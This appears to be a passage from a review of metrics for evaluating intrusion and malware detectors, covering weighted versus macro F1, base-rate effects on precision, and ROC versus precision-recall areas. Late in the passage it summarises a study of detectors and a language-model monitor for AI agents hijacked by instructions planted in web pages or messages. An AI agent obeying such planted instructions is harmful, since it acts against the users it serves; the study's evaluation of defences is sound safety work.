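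In an October 2026 experiment, Chakravorty and Elsayed (*Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, 2026) tried to detect cryptojacking, the use of someone else's computers to mine cryptocurrency. No public dataset of cloud cryptojacking exists, so they used DS2OS and NSL-KDD as substitutes. Their DS2OS test set had 104,381 normal records and 3,005 attacks. Attacks were also rare in the training data, and models trained on it labelled everything normal. Chakravorty and Elsayed therefore added 236,542 synthetic attack records, made by interpolating between real ones, to the training set only.

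The table compares that do-nothing behaviour with two kinds of trained model. One column is for the decision-tree models, four of which had nearly identical results, and another is for a nearest-neighbour model (KNN). Chakravorty and Elsayed did not print macro F1 or the do-nothing scores, but both can be calculated from their counts.

| | Everything "normal" | Tree-based models | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
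| Accuracy | 97.2% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Macro F1 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Attack precision | undefined | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Attack recall | 0 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Attack F1 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Missed attacks | 3,005 | 101 | 828 |
| False alarms | 0 | about 3,900 | 17 |

A program that never raises an alarm gets a weighted F1 of 0.96 on DS2OS, so a score of 0.97 is only slightly better than detecting no attacks. The tree-based models find 97% of the attacks, but 57% of their alerts are false. KNN raises hardly any false alarms but misses more than a quarter of the attacks. Its weighted F1 is two points higher than that of the tree-based models, which hides the fact that it misses 828 attacks and they miss 101. Chakravorty and Elsayed found that the near-perfect scores in earlier DS2OS studies came largely from a timestamp column, which gave the label away because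 the attacks had been recorded in consecutive blocks of time.

The same check works for Xu and colleagues' results. Normal traffic makes up 96.83% of their version of UNSW-NB15, a public intrusion dataset from 2015. If their test split has the same mix, a program that always answers "normal" gets a weighted F1 of 0.953. Their model scored 0.951 on the ten-class task, and the three models they compared it with scored between 0.876 and 0.918, so all four were below that program on the paper's main metric. The models may still be useful, since they find attacks. Xu and colleagues also print a confusion matrix and describe its diagonal as "remarkably clean", including for worms, which are 0.003% of the data. Weighted F1 can't support or contradict that claim, because all nine attack classes together have 3.2% of the weight.

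Weighted F1 is defensible when the total number of wrong labels matters most, because it describes performance on a typical test record, but accuracy does this too and is easier to interpret. Weighted F1 also does little harm when the classes are close to balanced. On Chakravorty and Elsayed's NSL-KDD test, the tree-based model XGBoost had a weighted F1 of 0.804 and an attack F1 of 0.798. On Xu and colleagues' second dataset, where 65% of the records are normal, a program that labels every record normal would have a weighted F1 of only 0.51, far below their model's 0.97.

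Other researchers prefer the macro average for the same reason that Xu and colleagues gave for preferring the weighted one. Moczkodan and Ragab (2026), in *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, use macro F1 as their headline metric on CICIDS2017 because weighted F1 "saturates near 1.0" for almost every model. *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025) uses macro F1 to tune a classifier of network security alerts so that it does well on the minority class. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* notes that the majority class may dominate weighted F1, and reports the raw counts, both averages and the attack-class scores for every test set, so readers can use the results whichever average they prefer.

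### What macro averages hide

Macro F1 weights all classes equally, but it can still hide a class that the classifier fails on. If the F1 of one class falls from 1 to 0, macro F1 falls by 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With five classes the drop is 0.20, which any reader would notice. With 24 classes it is 0.04, and with the 2,538 malware families that have ten or more files in EMBER2024 it is 0.0004. A classifier can have a macro F1 of 0.95 over 100 classes and never recognize five of them.

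Small classes cause the opposite problem. In the KDD'99 test data, U2R makes up 0.07% of the records but counts for a fifth of the macro average, and one U2R record affects macro recall as much as about 1,000 DoS records. Scores on tiny classes depend heavily on chance, and the macro average gives them the same weight as scores on large classes.

Moczkodan and Ragab's experiment has both problems. They compared nine models on 13 classes. The best macro F1 on a random split was 0.776, and the five leading models were within 0.022 of each other. No model detected the Infiltration class, which had four training windows (sequences of consecutive flows). Their 80/20 split would leave about one window of that class for testing. If a model got that window right, with no false alarms, its macro F1 would rise by 1/13, or 0.077, more than three times the spread among the five leading models. Moczkodan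 and Ragab do treat differences within one standard deviation as ties, and they plot F1 for each class, so readers can see the failure on Infiltration.

Researchers also change the average when they change the list of classes. Moczkodan and Ragab left out two attack classes that had fewer than two windows each. Mattsson and colleagues removed a class with two examples because they said it contributed little to learning and added noise. They also tried merging similar attack types, which reduced eleven classes to seven and raised the weighted F1 of their fine-tuned language model from 0.883 to 0.977. They kept the original eleven for their main results, since merging too many classes would turn the task back into a two-class one. These decisions can be sensible, but a class left off the list cannot lower the average, so researchers should name the classes they dropped or merged and give their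 sizes.

Opitz describes the geometric mean of the recalls (the K-th root of their product, for K classes), which drops further than the ordinary mean when one class has very low recall. For the winning KDD'99 entry, the geometric mean is 0.39 and the ordinary mean is 0.60. If any class has a recall of zero, the geometric mean is zero. This makes it a useful warning with five classes, but with hundreds of classes it will almost always be zero.

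### Hundreds of malware families

Averages can hide a lot in malware family classification, because there are many classes and most of them are tiny. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of malware for Apple computers, identifies 212 families, but just two, amos and evilquest, account for more than half of the malicious files. A classifier that recognized only those two would label more than half of the files correctly, yet its macro F1 would be below 0.01. For Android, *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026) reports that small families often have only one or two samples. It attributes the large families to organized groups with wide distribution networks and the small ones to individual developers, and warns that the small families are often high-risk or emerging threats.

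A family with one sample cannot be in both the training and the test data, so researchers set a minimum family size. In EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues counted 2,538 families with ten or more files. Dropping the rest would remove 63% of the 6,787 families but less than 3% of the files that have a family label. Accuracy and weighted F1 would hardly change, but macro F1 would become an average over a much easier set of classes. Macro scores from papers with different minimum sizes are therefore not comparable, even if the papers use the same data.

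Joyce and colleagues found 75 families that appear ten or more times in the EMBER2024 test set but never in the training set. A classifier that can only predict families it was trained on has a recall of zero for each of them. Readers also need to know whether the macro average includes those zeros or leaves the families out.

*What Malware Actually Does* (2026) shows how a single macro score can hide large differences between classes. The study classifies malware by its behaviour after infection, using the 24 families with at least ten recorded examples. On 267 test samples, accuracy was 0.689, weighted F1 was 0.677 and macro F1 was 0.582. A macro F1 of 0.58 could mean that every family scored 0.58, or that 14 families scored 1 and ten scored zero. The actual family scores are between these extremes. NanoCore, a remote-access program that makes a distinctive set of queries to the Windows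 registry, reached 0.974, while IcedID and Netwire were near zero. The other 22 families have a mean F1 of about 0.63, so the two failures explain only part of the low macro score. The failures may be partly bad luck, because only 15% of the samples were used for testing and a family with ten samples had one or two test examples.

Per-family results are needed even when the test data are balanced. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) tested a classifier on 17 families with 100 files each, so its macro and weighted F1 are both 0.803. The Seraph family had a recall of 0.98, among the highest, but a precision of 0.594, so reporting recall alone would have made the classifier look successful on Seraph. By these figures, the classifier labeled 165 files as Seraph, but 67 of them belonged to other families, a fifth of all its errors.

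*RawMal-TF* (2025) also used classes of almost equal size. Recall, averaged over five classifiers, ranged from 99% for the Makoob family to 35% for Noon, which the classifiers often confused with two similar families. A class can therefore have low recall without being rare. Some families are hard to tell apart, and more test data will not change that.

*Rethinking and Exploring String-Based Malware Family Classification* (2025) tests several ways of identifying a malware family from the text strings in a file, and publishes the scores for each family, including the poor ones. BazaLoader, BitRAT, BumbleBee and DanaBot score 0.00 under every method, while AsyncRAT scores 0.80 under some of them. The scores come in steps of 0.20, as they would with five test files per family, so a zero means five misses, not a proven inability to recognize the family. Readers could not work this out without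 the per-family table.

For a long-tailed problem of this kind, a paper can cover most of what the averages hide with a few additions:

- **The family list.** State how many families the training and test sets contain, the minimum size, and how many families and files that minimum removed.
- **A per-family table.** Give support, precision, recall and F1 for every family, in an appendix or, for thousands of families, in a data file.
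- **The number of families with recall near zero.** Give the cut-off, such as 0.10, and count families with very few test files separately, since a recall of zero on two files is weak evidence.
- **The worst recall.** Restrict it to families with a reasonable number of test files, because the minimum over a long tail is nearly always zero.
- **The spread.** Opitz suggests reporting the variance of a macro score over the classes when there are too many to list. Average recall for large, medium and small families is easier to read and shows where the failures are.

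A summary of the per-class scores for the 17 balanced families fits on one line in the main text: macro F1 0.80, median recall 0.79, lowest recall 0.66 (Agensla) and lowest precision 0.59 (Seraph).

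## Precision when attacks are rarer than in the test set

Recall depends only on the attacks in a test set, and the false positive rate depends only on the benign examples. Precision depends on both groups, so it changes with the base rate, the share of examples that are attacks. Security test sets usually contain a much larger share of attacks than a working network does, so precision measured on them is higher than the detector would achieve in use.

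### Computing precision at another base rate

Suppose a detector with recall R and false positive rate F examines N events, and a share π of them are attacks. It flags RπN attacks and F(1 − π)N benign events. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Classifier B from the first section has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 2%. With those rates fixed, its precision would be 0.98 on a test set that is half attacks, 0.29 at the 1% base rate of the invented example, and 0.04 at a base rate of 0.1%. At 0.1%, it would raise 25 false alarms for every attack it finds.

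Another form of the formula is easier to use in one's head:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × R / F

The likelihood ratio, R/F, is how many times more likely an attack is than a benign event to raise an alert. An alert is more likely right than wrong only if this ratio exceeds the number of benign events per attack. Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *When "Benign" Is Unverified* that this number is 99 at a base rate of 1%. They tested a program that looks for malware in copies of a Windows computer's memory. It had a recall of 0.44 and a false positive rate of 0.31, a ratio of only 1.41. Its precision was 0.69 on their data, where 61% of the memory copies were labelled malware. At a base rate of 1%, its precision would be 0.014, or about 70 false alarms for each true one. These rates come from only 41 memory copies, and Chudasama and colleagues doubt that all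 the "benign" ones were clean.

People who judge an alarm by the detector's quality and forget how rare attacks are commit the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, then among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill.

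### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations. Each day, its computers write about a million audit records (log entries about what users and programs do), and attackers attempt one or two intrusions. If there are two, and each leaves traces in ten records, then 20 records in a million are malicious, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

| False positive rate | Precision, recall 1.0 | Precision, recall 0.7 | False alarms a day, judging records | False alarms a day, judging events |
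|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 58% | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 12% | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1,000 | 100 |

The 1999 paper gives the first precision as 0.66%, a misprint that the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), corrects to 66%.

In the top row, lowering recall from 1.0 to 0.7 reduces precision by nine percentage points. Raising the false positive rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 reduces precision from 67% to 2%. Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate limits what an intrusion detector can do. A detector that correctly classifies 99.9% of benign records would look excellent in most results tables, but at this site 98% of its alarms would be false.

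The last two columns differ because Axelsson counted in two units. The base rate comes from records, but the daily totals come from 100,000 events of ten records each, and two of those events are intrusions. Two in 100,000 events is the same base rate as 20 in a million records, so precision is the same in either unit, but counting events gives a tenth as many false alarms. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states the unit and how many units a network produces in a day. Assuming ten records per intrusion also favours the detector. If each intrusion left one record among the million, precision in the top row would be 17% instead of 67%. Axelsson conceded that a more detailed study would use different units for different detectors and different kinds of intrusion.

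The argument depends on two assumptions. One is the base rate, which Axelsson called subjective. The conclusion holds even if the true rate is ten times higher, because with 20 intrusions a day instead of two, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would still have a precision of only 17%. But Axelsson also thought that intrusions would have to make up at least 30% of activity to change the conclusion, which is too strong. By the same formula, a base rate of 0.1% would raise that detector's precision to 50%.

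The other assumption is that a security officer will ignore alarms that are mostly false. One person could check a hundred false alarms and two real ones in a day, so the concern with the 1-in-1,000 detector is the officer's patience more than the workload. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most lose trust in a device by the time half its alarms are false. Axelsson also repeated old advice among burglars to defeat an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

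At this site, the probability that an event without an alarm is benign is above 99.99% for almost any detector. It would be 99.998% even for a detector that never raised an alarm, so a high value is not evidence that a detector is good.

In the journal version, Axelsson compared the target false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 with published results. All the anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour, had rates at least ten times higher. A few other systems came close to the target, including the best entrant in an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA. Axelsson suspected that this evaluation understated false alarms, because the benign background traffic hardly changed between the training and test data.

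### More than two classes

With several classes, false positives for one class can come from any of the others. Let πⱼ be the share of class j among all events, and let rⱼ꜀ be the share of class j's examples that the classifier labels c. Then

precision of class c = π꜀r꜀꜀ / Σⱼ πⱼrⱼ꜀

The values rⱼ꜀ are the cells of the row-normalized confusion matrix, so a reader who has that matrix can compute precision for any mix of classes.

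The winning KDD'99 entry labelled 42 connections as U2R, but eight of them were R2L and four were normal, so its U2R precision was 71%. According to Elkan, U2R was even rarer in the training data than in the test data, at 0.01% of connections. With the class shares of the training data, the formula gives a U2R precision of about 48%. The exact counts listed in *Fast Feature Reduction in intrusion detection datasets* (2013) give 49.5%; the difference comes from rounding the U2R share to 0.01%.

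Those shares describe a sample of about a tenth of the KDD'99 training data. The whole training set has the same 52 U2R records and 1,126 R2L records, but ten times as many normal connections, probes and floods. The table applies the winner's error rates to each mix.

| | Test data | 10% training sample | Whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| U2R share of connections | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
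| U2R precision | 71.4% | 49.5% | 9.6% |
| R2L share of connections | 5.2% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| R2L precision | 98.8% | 88.8% | 49.0% |

The calculation changes only the class sizes and assumes that the winner would make the same kinds of error at the same rates. The U2R figures also depend heavily on four mislabelled normal connections. If there had been two, the last U2R precision would be 17% instead of 9.6%. Precision would still fall as attacks became rarer, however, and even the whole training set is very different from a real network's traffic, since only a fifth of its connections are normal. If one connection in 100,000 were a U2R attack and all the others were normal, the winner's U2R precision would be 2%.

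### Measurements at several base rates

*PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025) tests phishing detectors at different base rates. Phishing websites imitate real ones to steal passwords or money. The researchers collected 617,000 web pages between July 2024 and December 2025, and took many of the benign ones from the browsing records of a security product's users. Phishing pages make up 24% of the full benchmark. From it, the researchers sampled 975 smaller test sets with base rates between 0.05% and 5%. They sampled many more sets at the lowest rates because each of those contains very few phishing pages.

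They tested four detectors: a linear model, a small neural network, a pretrained text model (GTE) that they trained further on phishing data, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received only instructions. The table gives each detector's precision, averaged over the test sets, at the threshold where it finds 90% of the phishing pages.

| Base rate | Linear model | Small network | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GTE |
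|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.896 | 0.905 | 0.935 | 0.975 |
| 5% | 0.595 | 0.614 | 0.786 | 0.858 |
| 1% | 0.219 | 0.234 | 0.415 | 0.543 |
| 0.1% | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.156 |
| 0.05% | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.039 | 0.089 |

At a base rate of 0.05%, the best detector blocks about ten legitimate pages for every phishing page it stops, and the linear model blocks about 66. A reader who saw only the results on the full benchmark would probably call all four detectors good. The formula implies a false positive rate of about 0.7% for GTE and 3.3% for the linear model, but GTE's lead looks small on the benchmark because the base rate there is 24%.

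The formula predicts most of the values in the table. From GTE's precision at a base rate of 24%, it gives 0.87 at 5% and 0.55 at 1%, close to the measured values. At 0.05% it gives 0.057, but the measured average is 0.089. The smallest test sets probably contain so few phishing pages that precision varies widely between them, and sets with high precision by chance raise the average.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven earlier evaluations of detectors for a newer kind of intrusion, the hijacking of AI agents. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail programs and payment services. An attacker can take control of an agent by planting instructions in a web page or message that it reads. The detectors examine the record of a finished session and flag it if the agent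 seems to have been hijacked. In the mixed test sets, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the examples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues built is a logistic regression (a simple linear model) that uses tool names and features of the agent's behaviour. The area under its ROC curve, which summarizes how well a detector's scores separate attacks from benign examples over all thresholds, was 0.879, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. At a threshold they fixed on the training data, the detector flagged 77% of the hijacked sessions and 19% of the others. Half of the test sessions were attacks, so its precision works out at 0.80. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.076. A team that audited 1,000 sessions would then get 203 alerts, about 15 of them real, and would miss about five of the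 20 attacks.

The 19% false positive rate averages over two kinds of benign session. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", benign sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. Hard negatives made up 27% of the benign sessions in the test. At the same 2% attack rate, precision would be 0.117 if all benign sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives.

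Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the mix of benign examples matters as much as rarity, though this depends on the ranges compared. Replacing the test set's benign mix with only hard negatives halves precision, as does lowering the attack rate from 2% to 1%. But precision varies threefold between the two extreme mixes and about eightfold between attack rates of 1% and 10%. Even with a stated base rate, a precision figure is incomplete without a description of the benign examples.

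Other detectors in the study did better. One that used the order of the tool calls had a precision of 0.238 at a 2% attack rate, though it found only 68% of the attacks. Another that used the full text of each session flagged no benign sessions. Its success came from how the benchmark's creators generated the data, and it did no better than chance when Abbasi and colleagues applied it to a second benchmark.

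They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. When the monitor ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, its precision at a 2% attack rate was 0.32 on one benchmark and 0.054 on the other. It found nearly the same share of attacks on both, but flagged 4% of benign sessions on the first and 31% on the second.

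The formula can correct for a different base rate, but not for a detector that behaves differently on new data. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from the logistic regression, as if every tool were new to it, its false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. A precision computed from test-set error rates is a forecast that holds only if the benign traffic in deployment resembles the benign traffic in the test.

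### When nobody knows the base rate

One objection to reporting precision at the deployment base rate is that researchers don't know that rate. Few organizations know how many attacks they miss, and the base rate differs between organizations and changes over time. Researchers who choose the base rate themselves can make a detector's precision look as high or as low as they like.

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, acknowledge that base rates are rarely known precisely and recommend reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. Their example is a hypothetical defence against fraudulent calls that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate calls. Its precision is 47.6% if 1% of calls are attacks, 8.3% at 0.1% and 0.9% at 0.01%. If 0.1% of calls are attacks, cutting interruptions to 0.1% of legitimate calls would raise precision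 from 8.3% to 47.4%.

A range of precision values can be so wide that it seems useless, so a paper should also report the number of false alarms per day, which barely depends on the base rate. The detector for networked medical devices from the section on the confusion matrix found 99.6% of attacks and flagged 0.9% of benign examples in a test set that was 63% attacks. The table shows what these rates would mean on a network with 100,000 events a day.

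| Base rate | Attacks a day | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% (as in the test) | 62,884 | 62,619 | 336 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 996 | 895 | 52.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 100 | 903 | 9.9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | about 10 | 904 | 1.1% |

When attacks are rare, nearly all events are benign, so the number of false alarms is close to the false positive rate times the traffic. Operators know their traffic, so they can forecast false alarms reliably as long as the false positive rate holds. For example, about 900 false alarms a day would take 75 hours to dismiss at five minutes each. A paper that gives false alarms per 100,000 benign events lets every operator do this calculation.

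Half the alerts would be real at a base rate of F / (F + R), which for the medical-device detector is 0.9%, or about one event in 110. Few people can estimate their base rate, but many could tell whether attacks make up more than one event in 110.

Which of two detectors has the higher precision does not depend on the base rate. The odds form of the formula multiplies the same π / (1 − π) by each detector's R/F, so the detector with the higher R/F always has the higher precision. This is why the four phishing detectors rank in the same order in every row of their table. The detector with the higher precision can still miss more attacks, and which detector has the higher F1 can change with the base rate.

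Operators can sometimes raise the base rate. Ho and colleagues suggest running checks only at high-stakes moments, such as a request to transfer money, when fraud makes up a larger share of events. This improves precision without changing the detector, but attacks that don't involve those moments go unchecked.

### How analysts cope with false alarms

A low precision can be acceptable if a check takes little effort relative to the harm it prevents. Ho and colleagues give the example of a callback before a large transfer, which may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. Staff in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organization's systems, check many alerts by hand, so the value of a detector's recall depends on how they handle alerts that are mostly false.

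Intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95%, according to *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes a platform for experiments with security analysts. "False alarm rate" here appears to mean the share of alarms that are false, not the share of benign events that raise an alarm. Axelsson uses the term in both senses. Research that *Cry Wolf* cites found that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common, which supports Axelsson's second assumption. But *Cry Wolf* notes that few quantitative experiments had measured how analysts perform at security tasks.

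Much of the other evidence comes from asking practitioners. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in SOCs, who confirmed that their tools produce many false positives and that someone has to check them by hand. In a further study, 21 practitioners attributed most of these to "benign triggers", which are correct alarms explained by legitimate behaviour in the organization. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that the company keeps because an old system needs it.

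Benign triggers make it harder to compare test results with practice. A labelled test set treats every event as either an attack or benign, but many alerts in a SOC are accurate and still not worth acting on. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a study by Yang, Chen and colleagues of the alerts in a working SOC, also separates attempted attacks from true ones. A detector that flags a failed break-in scores a true positive on a test set, although the analyst may have nothing to do. The share of alerts that lead to action can therefore be lower than the precision the formula gives.

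SOCs often respond by adding more software. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) lists tools, many of them based on machine learning, that classify, rank or group alerts before a person sees them. It also cites the criticism that these are "end of pipe" solutions, which handle the flood of alerts without fixing the detection rules that cause it.

A second stage can still help because the formula applies to it with a higher base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, the medical-device detector would raise about 1,000 alerts a day, 10% of them real. A classifier that examined only those alerts would therefore have a base rate of 10%. If it kept 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones, about 180 alerts would remain, half of them real, but ten more attacks would be missed each day. Its developers would have to measure those two rates on the first detector's alerts, because benign events that the first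 detector has already misclassified are likely to be harder than average to classify.

Teams also write exceptions into their detection rules so that a rule no longer fires for a particular program or user. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that these exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. Each one removes false alarms, but it also suppresses alarms for attacks that match it. If a team adds exceptions after evaluating the detector, the published recall doesn't account for the attacks they hide.

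## Decision thresholds, curves and single-number scores

A detector's recall and false positive rate, taken as given in the previous section, depend on its decision threshold, which an operator can change at any time. A published precision, recall or F1 score therefore describes the detector at only one threshold.

### One detector at two thresholds

Suppose a detector scores ten events, four of which are attacks. The table lists the events from highest score to lowest. The last three columns give the results when the threshold is just below an event's score, so the detector flags that event and every event above it.

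| Score | True class | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | attack | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.92 | attack | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | benign | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.74 | attack | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 0.61 | benign | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.48 | attack | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | benign | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.22 | benign | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.11 | benign | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
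| 0.04 | benign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At a threshold of 0.9 the detector raises two alerts, both for real attacks, and misses two others. Its precision is 1.00, its recall 0.50 and its F1 0.67. At 0.4 it raises six alerts and finds all four attacks, but two of the alerts are false. Its precision is 0.67, its recall 1.00 and its F1 0.80. A paper could report either set of figures for this model. A team with time for only two investigations would prefer the first threshold, despite its lower F1.

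Lowering the threshold never reduces recall or the false positive rate, because the detector only adds alerts. Precision can rise or fall. It falls from 1.00 to 0.67 when the detector flags the third event and rises to 0.75 when it flags the fourth.

### The ROC curve and the precision-recall curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or ROC area, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign event. The ten events form 24 pairs of one attack and one benign event. The attack scores higher in 21 of them, so the ROC area is 21/24, or 0.875. Random scores would give about 0.5.

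A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Researchers usually measure the area under it by average precision, the mean of the precisions at the thresholds at which the classifier first catches each attack. In this example, average precision is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.85. Random scores would give an expected area of roughly the base rate, which is 0.40 here.

If every benign event occurred ten times, the ROC curve and its area would stay the same, because the false positive rate is the share of benign events that are misclassified. Average precision would fall from 0.85 to 0.60, because there would be ten times as many false alarms.

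Arp and colleagues illustrate the difference with a detector that finds 99% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, on data with one attack per hundred benign events. Its ROC curve passes close to the top left corner of the plot, where a perfect detector would be. But with 10,000 benign events for every 100 attacks, the detector raises 100 false alarms for 99 true ones. Its precision is about 50%, which the precision-recall curve shows directly. To get that number from the ROC curve, a reader has to know the class ratio and think to apply the base-rate formula.

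### The dispute over which area to report

Many researchers conclude from examples like this that they should report the area under the precision-recall curve (PR area) whenever the classes are imbalanced. They often cite Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015). *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* tested simulated classifiers on 1,000 positive examples with either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. At one point on its ROC curve, a classifier found 500 positives and raised 160 false alarms in the balanced data but 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Its precision fell from 76% to 24%, although the point on the ROC curve was the same. Another classifier had the same ROC area of 0.8, but it put more positives at the very top of its ranking and had a higher PR area.

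Saito and Rehmsmeier then tested real programs that search genomes for the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes. One test set had 111 genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the highest ROC area, 0.886, and a PR area of 0.054. MiRFinder had the highest PR area, 0.106, but a ROC area of only 0.772. All five programs did better than chance, which would give a PR area of 0.008, but a biologist using any of them would have mostly checked false positives, which the ROC areas alone would not suggest.

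For the EMBER2024 malware benchmark, Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal had detected at first. On these files combined with the 303,000 benign files from the ordinary test set, their standard classifier had a ROC area of 0.954 and a PR area of 0.572. On the ordinary test set, where half the files are malicious, both areas were 0.997.

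McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that imbalance is not a reason to prefer the PR area when comparing models. For each attack, they consider the highest threshold that still catches it. The ROC area is 1 minus the average false positive rate at these thresholds, and the PR area is the average precision. Precision is the share of flagged events that are attacks, so a false alarm near the top of the ranking, where few events are flagged, lowers the PR area more than one further down.

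In the ten-event example, two benign events are ranked directly above an attack, one at 0.85 above the attack at 0.74 and the other at 0.61 above the attack at 0.48. Swapping either pair raises the ROC area from 0.875 to 0.917. Average precision rises from 0.854 to 0.917 if the upper pair is swapped, but only to 0.888 if the lower pair is. McDermott and colleagues proved that, for any ranking, correcting such a mistake at a higher score raises the PR area more, while the ROC area rises by the same amount wherever the mistake is.

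They therefore recommend the ROC area for comparisons with no particular use in mind, and for uses such as cancer screening, where a missed case is far worse than a false alarm and the threshold will be low. They recommend the PR area when only the top of the ranking matters and false positives are expensive, as when choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests.

McDermott and colleagues also found that the PR area can favour groups with more positives. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%. When they repeatedly picked whichever random change to the ranking raised the PR area most, the ranking got worse within the 1% group. When they picked by ROC area, it improved within both groups. Their proof requires well-calibrated scores for the group with fewer positives, and on four real datasets the results were mixed where the two groups had similar rates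 of positives. If the effect carries over to security, a company that chooses a detector by its PR area over all machines could get better detection on its heavily attacked web servers but worse detection on its quiet file servers.

They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim the PR area is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim. The claim is still common. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a method for imbalanced classification, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for it. *SEED* (2026), a malware detector that researchers keep updating as malware changes, uses the PR area as its main metric partly because it suits imbalanced tasks.

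Saito and Rehmsmeier showed that ROC plots and areas give people a poor idea of how many alerts will be real. The critique doesn't dispute this, but it does show that a low PR area on rare positives is no evidence that the PR area ranks models better. A separate reason to prefer the PR area in security is that analysts can investigate only a limited number of alerts, so mistakes near the top of the ranking usually do more harm than mistakes further down, as in the molecule example. A team that automatically blocks known-bad files and a team that reviews everything suspicious on a few critical servers may reasonably disagree about this, since the reviewing team might accept many false alarms to miss nothing.

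The PR area also has a weakness, because it depends on the base rate of the test set. About 81% of the connections in the KDD'99 test data are attacks, so a detector with random scores would have a PR area of about 0.81. Joyce and colleagues report almost equal ROC areas for their Android and PDF classifiers on evasive malware, 0.910 and 0.907, but PR areas of 0.237 and 0.784. They conclude that the Android files were particularly difficult to detect. However, 1.1% of the Android test files were malicious, compared with 11.8% of the PDF files, and this difference alone would produce a large gap in PR area. Readers need the base rate next to every PR area, and they can't compare PR areas from test sets with different base rates.

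Software can compute the area under a precision-recall (PR) curve in more than one way. Drawing straight lines between the curve's points gives the wrong area, and Saito and Rehmsmeier warn that this matters most when the points are far apart. That happens when a test set has few attacks or many events share a score. A paper should state whether it used average precision or another method.

### Recall at a low false positive rate

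The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves both include thresholds that nobody would use. False positive rates of 10% or more take up nine tenths of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, but at those rates a network with 100,000 benign events a day would have at least 10,000 false alarms a day. The simplest remedy is to pick a tolerable false positive rate and report recall at that rate.

The standard EMBER2024 classifier finds 94.48% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%, which is 3,030 of the test set's 303,000 benign files. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need rates below 0.1%, and that researchers need large test sets to tell classifiers apart at such rates. A rate of 0.1% means 303 false alarms on this test set, but only one on a test set with 1,000 benign files. Joyce and colleagues plot the ROC curve with the false positive rate on a logarithmic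 scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%.

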